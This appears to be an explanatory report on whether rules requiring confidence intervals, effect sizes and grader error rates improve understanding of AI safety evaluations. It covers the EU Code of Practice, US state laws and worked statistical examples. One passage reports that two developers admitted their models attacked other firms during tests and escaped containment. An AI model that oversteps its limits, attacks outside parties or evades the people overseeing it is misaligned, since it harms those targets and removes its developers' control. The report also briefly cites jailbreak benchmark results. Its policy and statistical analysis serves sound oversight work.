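# Does mandated statistical reporting improve understanding of AI safety evaluation results?

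## What would it mean for a reporting rule to improve understanding?

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm. They check, for instance, whether a model can guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon, or break into a computer network on its own. Many publish the results, and since August 2025 European law has required the developers of the most advanced models to carry out evaluations and document some of them. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have begun to specify which statistics should accompany the scores. These requirements may add a line of figures to each document without helping anyone understand the results better.

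### Safety evaluations, their authors and their readers

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Most consist of a set of tasks and a way of scoring what the model does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, describes a typical one in which the model reads a short account of a virology experiment and answers questions about what went wrong in the laboratory. A lack of hands-on technique stops many would-be attackers, so a model that gives expert advice on technique removes an obstacle.

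A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but longer answers need a judge, either a person or a second language model working from a scoring guide. Other evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. For example, evaluators might compare a group that uses the model with a group that uses an internet search. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

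The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a public document that describes a model and its safety evaluations. Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice must also give a fuller document, called a Model Report, to the EU AI Office, which supervises such models. Outside evaluators, government institutes and academics publish their own results.

Readers of evaluation results want different things. A regulator needs to know whether the developer has met its obligations, and an auditor needs to know whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Journalists want a short, true sentence. A customer may be choosing between two models, and the developer's executives have to decide whether to release one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a reporting tool with separate displays for research and policy readers. They argue that readers can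 act on a score only if they can see what the test measured and under what assumptions.

Five statistical terms recur in this debate. A point estimate is a single figure, such as a 15% success rate, given without its uncertainty. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. An effect size is how large a difference is, not whether a difference was detected. Grader error rates are how often the person or program scoring the answers passes answers that should fail or fails answers that should pass. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists.

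*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The interval covers only sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of tasks or runs. It leaves out non-sampling error, such as error from a badly chosen test, which more tasks would not remove.

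### From a rule to a better decision

Between a reporting rule and a better decision lie four steps:

1. Reported: the statistic appears in the document.
2. Calculated correctly: the developer used a method that fits the data and the question.
3. Understood: the reader takes from the statistic what it supports, and no more.
4. Used: the statistic has a bearing on the conclusion or the decision.

A legislator can require a report to include a number and can penalise a wrong one. A rule has much less influence over the last two steps, in which other people interpret the number and use it to make decisions.

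A developer can do the arithmetic correctly and still report the wrong interval. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula gives a valid interval for the wider population but too wide an interval for the fixed questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so if a developer doesn't say which accuracy an interval estimates, readers have to guess which one it describes.

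Statistics are hard to understand correctly, even for specialists. ISED makes a common mistake when it explains a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with different but similar questions. A repeat of the same size would have its own sampling error, so its score would fall outside the first 95% interval about one time in six, rather than the one in twenty that ISED's explanation implies.

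A reader who understands a figure may still do nothing with it. When US regulators tested new mortgage disclosures on the public, a critic on a blog run by the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the testers had wrongly assumed understanding leads directly to better decisions. Mortgages are very different from AI, but readers of AI evaluations can also understand a number without acting on it.

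An invented case shows how all this can play out. A developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a certain class of hacking tasks. The developer tries a new model on 50 such tasks, and the model completes 6. The system card gives the result as 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 24%. The statistic is there and it is right. The slide for the release committee reads "12%, below threshold", and the committee approves the release. A journalist then writes that the company is 95% confident its model is safe. Nobody has noticed that the interval runs past 20%, which means that the test cannot rule out the very rate the policy exists to catch. A committee that had used the interval could still have released the model, but it would have had to explain why a rate of 24% was tolerable, or else pay for more tasks. (Twelve completions in 100 tasks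 would have brought the upper end to just under 20%.)

### Two rival claims about required statistics

People who favour required statistics expect them to expose weak evidence. NIST argues that when evaluators leave their assumptions implicit or quantify uncertainty badly, the results can become "difficult or impossible to interpret" and to base decisions on. There is some evidence from AI that statistics can expose weak results. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library of that name, reanalyses one public comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Anyone who saw only the ranking would have taken those gaps for real. However, the comparison was a general leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether safety evaluations contain as many such gaps.

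The same camp expects required statistics to discipline the developer before anyone else reads the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests at the time, recommends power analysis to check whether a test can settle the question. A developer that must publish the power of a 50-task test has a reason to run a bigger test or draw a more modest conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that lacked such discipline, including the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals*, an early call for rigour from an outside evaluator, argues that results in which people lack confidence are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, such as an order not to deploy that a company might go to court over.

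The opposing case comes from legal scholarship on disclosure, and its evidence is not about AI. Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that mandates neither inform people nor improve their decisions, and often hurt the people they are meant to help. They blame the politics behind the mandates, the incentives of those who must disclose, and recipients' limited ability to use the information. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

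For AI, the prediction is that staff will add an interval under every score and a lawyer will confirm that it is there, but nobody will use it and the conclusions will not change. People who want better AI reporting take this risk seriously. McCaslin and colleagues made avoiding superficial compliance their first design goal, and replaced vague prompts about how a test was developed with narrower ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. ISED warns that overly rigid formats invite gaming. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists impose a heavy cognitive burden, and that forms which evaluators must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted in the past.

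The sceptics' evidence may not carry over well to Model Reports. Ben-Shahar's examples include online terms that everybody clicks through, whereas the readers of a Model Report are officials whose job is to read it. The thesis is also disputed for the kinds of disclosure it was written about. *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review, argues that the two scholars overreach and leave out many cases in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work.

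In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) conclude from case studies of eight major transparency policies, none of them about AI, that disclosure works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decision-making of both those who use it and those who disclose it. A release committee with a numerical threshold has a routine that could include a confidence interval, but a journalist on deadline mostly does not.

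The two claims can also both be true, at different steps. Required statistics might expose weak evidence to the few people able to reanalyse it without changing how anyone else reads the results. They might even work with hardly any outside readers, if developers test more to avoid publishing a wide interval. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe calorie counts on US menus as an attempt to enlist restaurants as well as their patrons, and a statistics rule could likewise affect developers more than readers. Proof that developers draw the same conclusions from the same small tests, now with intervals attached, would refute that version of the first claim, but proof that readers ignore disclosures would not.

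### What evidence would tell them apart

Researchers can test the first step, whether a rule increases reporting, by counting what developers report. McCaslin and colleagues give a full point, half a point or nothing for each of 28 criteria, one of which asks for uncertainty measures and the number of runs. Reuel and colleagues count reporting across some 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, although they audit AI evaluation in general, not just safety evaluation. Such counts don't show whether an evaluation is sound. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can meet their standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it discloses enough for outsiders to spot the flaws. Attributing a rise in the count to a rule also requires a comparison, since developers might already have been starting to report more.

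The second step requires someone to redo the calculation from the score on each task, which is the input the *evalci* software uses. Developers cannot always share these scores. Publishing the contents of a bioweapons test could be dangerous, and a published test may end up in the next model's training data and become useless. Government institutes and other trusted parties may therefore have to reanalyze safety results.

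Reader experiments test the third step. An experimenter would give one group of readers a bare point estimate and another group the same result with its interval and error rates, then ask both what the result shows. Similar answers would support the sceptics. Different answers would not be enough to show better understanding, because the statistics might only have made readers warier of every result. Readers who understood the statistics better would doubt weak results more without losing confidence in strong ones. It also matters whether the readers in the experiment resemble the officials and executives who make the decisions.

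Only records of decisions, such as committee minutes, release memos or a regulator's request for a larger test, can test the fourth step. A researcher would look for a case in which a wide interval or a high grader error rate changed a decision, and would compare developers under the rule with developers outside it. Few such records are public. EU law requires the authorities to keep what they obtain about these models confidential, and outsiders see at most summarised versions of the Model Reports. So AI research can already supply counts and some reanalysis, but most evidence about readers and decisions has to come from other fields.

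### Law, code and voluntary standard

The word "mandated" covers rules of very different force. The clear legal duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (in practice the most advanced ones) to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does not specify any particular statistic.

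The EU Code of Practice falls between voluntary and mandatory. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls it a voluntary tool and promises developers that sign it a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same legal duty, unless it complies with a harmonised European standard. Because the duty applies whether or not a developer signs, the Code's reporting requirements come close to a mandate for signatories. Signing does not provide a safe harbour, since the Code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and the Act reserves the presumption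 of conformity for harmonised standards. On paper, the Code also goes some way towards the fourth step, since signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with a model on the basis of their risk assessment.

Purely voluntary standards, such as STREAM, have no such duty behind them. Another example is the US institute's draft guidance on automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was released for comment with "voluntary adoption" as its stated aim. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, likewise advises outside evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and to check automated graders against human judgement. It places the interpretation of results outside its scope, so its advice covers only the first two steps.

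How binding a reporting rule is affects what evidence about it can show. A developer that adopts a voluntary standard may well have been careful already, so its good reports are weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would report under a mandate.

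## Which statistics do current rules require developers to report?

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice has the most detailed reporting rules for safety evaluations. A developer that follows the chapter must give the AI Office detailed information about its tests, including samples of the model's output, but does not have to report a confidence interval or a grader error rate. The Code mentions sample size, statistical significance and statistical power only as examples of how a developer may show that a test was sound. California's law on advanced models requires much less, and the guidance that recommends reporting uncertainty is voluntary.

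### What goes into a Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what signatories must report about "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. Every signatory must consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

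Under Measure 7.3, the developer must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks, and describe how it ran the tests, which tasks they contained, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also explain how the scores compare with human baselines (where applicable) and across model versions and test settings. The word "all" makes it harder to report only reassuring results, although the developer makes the first judgement about which results are relevant.

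The human baseline lets readers calculate something close to an effect size. If a model answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions correctly and a group of virologists answers 40%, the difference is 20 points. That difference is much weaker evidence if there were five virologists than if there were fifty, but Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require developers to report how many people were in the baseline group. The scoring requirement has a similar omission. A developer can describe its scoring by writing "a language model marked the answers against a guide" without reporting how often that model was wrong.

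Developers must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help others interpret the results independently. Five is very few for checking a grader. If a grader marks one answer in ten wrongly, an official who checks five random answers has about a 59% chance of finding no errors. With 50 answers, that chance falls to about half a percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must then supply a "sufficiently large number". Officials could then estimate the error rate themselves, which is arguably better than reading the developer's own figure, but they would need to know enough about virology or hacking to mark the answers.

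Elsewhere, the Code requires signatories to explain the uncertainties in their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. They must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and state the uncertainties behind that forecast, which may be a range or a probability distribution. The line on evaluation results has no such requirement, so signatories can report a test score as a bare percentage.

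An official could still find a basis for demanding intervals. Measure 7.3 calls for the results and "any information relevant to understanding them", followed by a list introduced by "including". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the list can extend to other items. One recital adds that the measures should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. It is hard to argue that a score's uncertainty is irrelevant to understanding the score. Even so, the AI Office would have to make this case, and a developer could reply that the drafters would have asked for uncertainty explicitly if they had wanted it.

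### Significance and power as examples

Appendix 3.1 requires a developer's main evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Results are internally valid if they are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. They are externally valid if they are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They are reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

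The glossary says that developers may show internal validity by, for example, using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power. They may also re-run tests under different conditions, keep test questions out of the training data, inspect the model's outputs in detail, and report how far human markers agree. For external validity, they might document how the test differs from the real world. For reproducibility, they might give the AI Office their data and code, or have an independent party repeat the test.

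Developers must therefore run sound tests, but using statistics to show that the tests are sound is optional. A developer could choose not to calculate statistical power and rely instead on repeated runs and close reading of outputs. It could also calculate power but leave it out of the Model Report, since the glossary mentions "measuring" significance and power but not publishing them.

There are good reasons to write a rule this way. According to the glossary, how developers show internal validity will differ between risks and methods. Statistical power makes sense for a trial that compares novices who have a model with novices who have only a search engine. It makes much less sense when experts spend a week trying whatever they can think of to get dangerous help from a model, because there is no fixed effect to detect and no fixed number of attempts. If the rule required a power figure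 for every evaluation, developers would have to report one for the expert exercise too, and it would mean very little.

The drawback is that two developers can both comply and still leave readers unable to compare their results. The choice of examples is also odd. They include significance, which indicates whether a test detected a difference, but not the size of the difference or its confidence interval. If a test is small enough, a developer could find "no significant increase" in a dangerous ability almost regardless of what the model can do. Reporting the test's statistical power would reveal this problem, but a developer may report significance without it.

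The standard in Appendix 3 of the Code applies to the full assessment that a developer must carry out, at a minimum, before putting a model on the market. Signatories also run what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations during training and at other trigger points, and these need not follow Appendix 3.

### Thresholds and safety margins

Two other parts of a Model Report could force a developer to explain what its numbers mean. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these margins must allow for the limits of the tests, such as failing to elicit all of the model's capabilities.

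This is the closest the Code comes to a rule about interpretation. The developer in the earlier example, whose model completed 12% of hacking tasks against a threshold of 20%, would have to explain why a margin of eight percentage points is enough. A careful developer would mention that the interval extends to 24%, above the threshold. But the Code doesn't require the margin to be based on an interval, and the same overview says that risk estimates may be qualitative. A developer may place the model in the "low" box of a risk matrix and justify that rating in words.

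Appendix 2.2 of the Code mentions a margin of error in its conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one whose risks the developer has already assessed. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must not know of any difference in its design or abilities that would materially raise the risk. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must also be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code doesn't define this phrase, which can be read in at least two ways.

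Suppose the older model answers 200 of 400 questions correctly (50%) and the new one answers 212 (53%). If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 7 points either way. A developer might say the new model passes because the 3-point rise is well inside that margin. But this reasoning makes a less precise test easier to pass. With only 100 questions, the margin would be about 14 points, so even a 10-point rise would pass.

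Under the other reading, the possible difference must itself be negligible. The developer decides how large a rise would matter, say 2 points, and then has to show that the true rise is probably smaller. The 400-question test fails because the data are compatible with a rise of nearly 10 points. To pass, the developer would need a longer test or a lower score.

The second reading seems to fit the Code better. The same appendix tells signatories to allow for uncertainty, including measurement errors, by building in a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which would be strange if uncertainty counted in the developer's favour. However, signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and they judge for themselves how wide a margin is sufficient.

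If a model counts as "similarly safe" for a given risk, the developer needs no independent external evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. The Code separately exempts similarly safe models from the published summary. The developer must justify the classification in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it. But officials would be relying on short benchmarks and the developer's account of them to decide whether anyone else should test the model.

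### Who receives the numbers, and when

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version straight away. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the evaluation results. Officials may therefore not see those results until up to three weeks after the model is on the market.

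Developers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model reaches the market, and hand it over on request. It is unclear whether "results" means a score for each task or only the totals. This matters because nobody can properly recalculate an interval from totals alone when tasks come in related groups or the model attempted each one several times. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in the Model Report.

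Everyone else receives far less information. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results, but the developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A sentence such as "our tests did not indicate a material increase in biological risk" could meet this requirement without any numbers. Developers may publish more in their system cards, but the Code doesn't require it. The Code therefore guarantees the fewest statistics to journalists and customers, who probably need the most help understanding them.

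### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

The duties on the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI developers before the regulator, and 29 August was a Saturday.

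Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data. The other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. These accounts give only the subjects of the questions, so they don't show whether officials asked about sample sizes or grader errors, though officials could have done so when asking about external evaluations and Article 55.

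The summer's security incidents probably influenced the requests more than any concern about statistics did. The requests came weeks after a series of such incidents at leading AI companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other firms during tests, and a regulator will first want to know how the models got out.

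The requests do give the AI Office some leverage over the statistics developers report. According to Mondaq, each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the Office can run its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient. A developer that reported a 12% success rate without disclosing that it had discarded the most successful runs would be taking a serious risk. Fines for breaches such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

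Using these powers well takes skilled people. In a statement on the final text, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and hire technical talent faster. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the chapter. With so few reports to read, a well-staffed unit could recalculate the important results itself, so missing intervals would matter less. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

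The same statement called on the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply, and guidance would be the easiest way to settle what a "negligible margin of error" is. The Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, is already a forum for such questions. The European Commission says it exists so that signatories apply the Code coherently.

The AI Office's public work on evaluation has so far concentrated on who should do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. In November 2026, the Office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's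 *Call for participants* lists questions about qualifications, access and transparency, including which methods, findings and evidence these evaluators may publish and how their reports should mark redactions that affect the conclusions. None of the listed questions is about how to report uncertainty, though the list is open-ended.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is less demanding and doesn't specify any statistics that developers must report. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries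 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law has no general rule about keeping test records, although a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

However, SB 53 does address interpretation by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

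If the developer with the 12% score announces that its tests "rule out" a 20% success rate, its own data show that the claim is false. If it says only that the model scored 12%, below the threshold, the statement is literally true, and a prosecutor would have to argue that leaving out the interval made it materially misleading. The developer would reply that it reported the score honestly and that other companies report theirs the same way. The ban therefore works well against overclaiming but poorly against omission. It may even encourage vagueness, because a prosecutor has little to check a company's claims against when the company publishes few numbers. However, a company that has published its interval will find it easier to show good faith.

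New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by requiring large developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. These records would have helped a regulator recalculate an interval or check a grader, regardless of what the developer published. Lawmakers then amended the act to bring it much closer to California's SB 53, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, like SB 53, requires summaries of assessment results.

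Summaries are a poor way to report statistics, because writers have to decide what to leave out and tend to cut the qualifications before the headline figure. But lawmakers can name a specific statistic when they have settled on one. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, prescribes the ratio that an audit must report.

### Accuracy metrics and voluntary guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a specific statistic. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. Providers choose the metrics, and the article doesn't require an uncertainty interval around them. A company could declare that its software is 94% accurate without saying that it tested the software on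 50 cases, or that the errors fell mostly on one group of applicants. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as machinery.

The guidance that does address uncertainty, from NIST (its draft on automated tests, AI 800-2), ISED, the International Network and STREAM, has no legal force of its own, but it may acquire some through the Code. The Code's first recital says that appropriate risk management will often require developers to adopt at least the state of the art, and another says that they may be able to rely on international standards. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as whatever method developers of these models accept as the best at the time. If most developers reported intervals with their scores, the AI Office could more easily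 tell the rest that a bare percentage was not rigorous. But developers could also help to set a low standard for one another by all leaving intervals out.

| Instrument | Force | Statistics named | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to meet a legal duty | Human baselines where applicable; sample size, significance and power as examples only | AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | Legal duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
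| California SB 53 | State law | None | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | State law | None | The public and the state | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | EU law, for high-risk systems | Accuracy, with metrics of the provider's choice | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, issued as a draft | Measures of uncertainty | Readers of evaluation reports | None |
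| International Network's best-practice document | Voluntary | Standard errors or confidence intervals; checks on automated graders | Readers of evaluation reports | None (published July 2026) |
| ISED guidance, Canada | Voluntary | Confidence intervals | Readers of evaluation reports | None |

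## How are uncertainty, effect size and error rates calculated, and what does each tell a reader?

One set of test results can produce several different intervals, all correctly calculated, because each formula accounts for different sources of uncertainty. In an invented example, a developer sends 200 prompts asking for dangerous help to both an old model and a new one. Another language model, acting as the grader, flags 20 of the old model's answers and 30 of the new model's as harmful, so the rate of harmful answers rises from 10% to 15%.

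### Is the rise real?

Another 200 prompts of the same kind would give slightly different rates. The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 2.1 percentage points for the old model and 2.5 for the new one. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

SE of difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.033

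A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

95% interval = 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.033 ≈ −0.015 to 0.115

The new model's rate is therefore 5 points higher, with an interval from about −1.5 to 11.5. The data fit anything from a slight improvement to a rise of more than 11 points. Because the interval includes zero, the rise is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

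The two models may still differ in safety, because the test has little statistical power. If the true rate had risen from 10% to 15%, a test of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the increase. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 20%.

A reader who wants to compare two models needs the interval for the difference between their rates. Many charts show a separate interval for each model, and readers tend to assume, wrongly, that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference. With 500 prompts per model and the same rates, the separate intervals would overlap, at 7.4% to 12.6% and 11.9% to 18.1%, but the interval for the difference would be 0.9 to 9.1 percentage points, which excludes zero.

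Most readers want to know how likely it is that the new model is worse, and a confidence interval doesn't give that probability. A Bayesian calculation does, if the analyst first assumes how likely each possible rate was before the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends such calculations for small tests, assuming beforehand that all rates are equally likely. On that assumption, the new model has about a 93% chance of having the higher rate. A release committee would probably react very differently to "not statistically significant" and "93% likely to be worse", although both are fair descriptions of the same answers.

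### Five points or one and a half times

The size of the change can also be put in more than one way. The difference is 5 points and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio has its own interval, which analysts calculate on a logarithmic scale, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of harmful answers:

95% interval for the ratio = exp( ln(p₂/p₁) ± 1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂) ) ≈ 0.88 to 2.55

The difference is more useful for estimating harm. If people send the model 1,000 such requests, a 5-point rise means about 50 more harmful answers. A ratio of 1.5 could describe that same rise, or a rise from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The ratio is better for showing that a safeguard has weakened while the rates are still low. Readers need at least one of the two original rates to convert between the difference and the ratio.

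A third measure, the odds ratio, is easy to mistake for the ratio of rates. It is the ratio of two odds, where the odds of a harmful answer are the rate divided by one minus the rate. In the example, the odds ratio is 1.59, close to the ratio of rates, 1.5. The two measures differ more as rates rise. If one model completes 50% of hacking tasks and another completes 80%, the ratio of rates is 1.6 but the odds ratio is 4, so a headline calling the second model "four times as likely" to complete a task would be badly wrong.

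*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and reported its main result as the difference. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.7. The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smallest, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them.

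### When prompts resemble one another

The calculation so far treats the 200 prompts as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, for example by changing the name of the chemical or the asker's claimed profession. A model that complies with one version will often comply with the others, so each extra version adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

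The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if two versions of a template are no more alike than any two prompts, and 1 if all versions of a template always give the same result. With m versions per template, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 200 prompts are 40 templates with five versions each, and the correlation between results within a template, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3, which widens the interval for the difference from −1.5 to 11.5 points to about −6 to 16. The rates stay at 10% and 15%, so a reader who sees only the rates can't tell that the uncertainty is larger.

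An analyst with the score for each prompt doesn't need to assume a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to the testing of language models. The method takes every pair of prompts that share a template, multiplies the distances of their two scores from the average, and adds up the products:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

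Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all pairs of different prompts i and j within the same template, counted in both orders. If prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's calculations on results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on a test with many questions per reading passage, but only 1.1 times on another reading test. He recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

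In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew many small tests from larger pools of real results to check how much clustering matters. School mathematics problems generated from templates had a ρ of about 0.74. When a test had 100 of these problems from only 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the model's true score just 51% of the time. Programming tasks from the same software project resembled one another far less, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. In the 200-prompt example, a ρ of 0.74 would widen the interval to about −8 to 18 points, while a ρ of 0.03 would leave it almost unchanged.

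Safety tests can have the same structure as Qiu's two tests, which don't measure safety. For instance, Maple and colleagues applied their jailbreaks to the same 264 starting prompts, 24 for each type of harm. The jailbreak versions of one starting prompt are related to each other in the same way as versions of a template.

Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are very few clusters. Qiu tested a similar method, which repeatedly resamples whole templates, and with 10 templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. So few templates provide too little information about how templates differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly worked better, with 93% to 98% coverage for ordinary success rates. A developer who has run similar tests before could do the same.

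### When both models answer the same prompts

The usual formula for a difference has another weakness, which often makes the interval too wide. It treats the two models as if each had answered its own separate set of prompts. In practice developers usually give both models the same set, and some prompts are harder to refuse than others for any model. A paired comparison removes that shared difficulty by looking at the change on each prompt. Miller gives a formula that needs only the two standard errors and r, the correlation between the models' scores across prompts:

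paired SE = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Suppose 15 prompts produce harmful answers from both models, 5 from the old model only, and 15 from the new model only. The totals are still 20 and 30, and r is about 0.56. If the prompts are independent, the interval shrinks to about 0.7 to 9.3 points. It now excludes zero, so the rise is statistically significant with no additional data.

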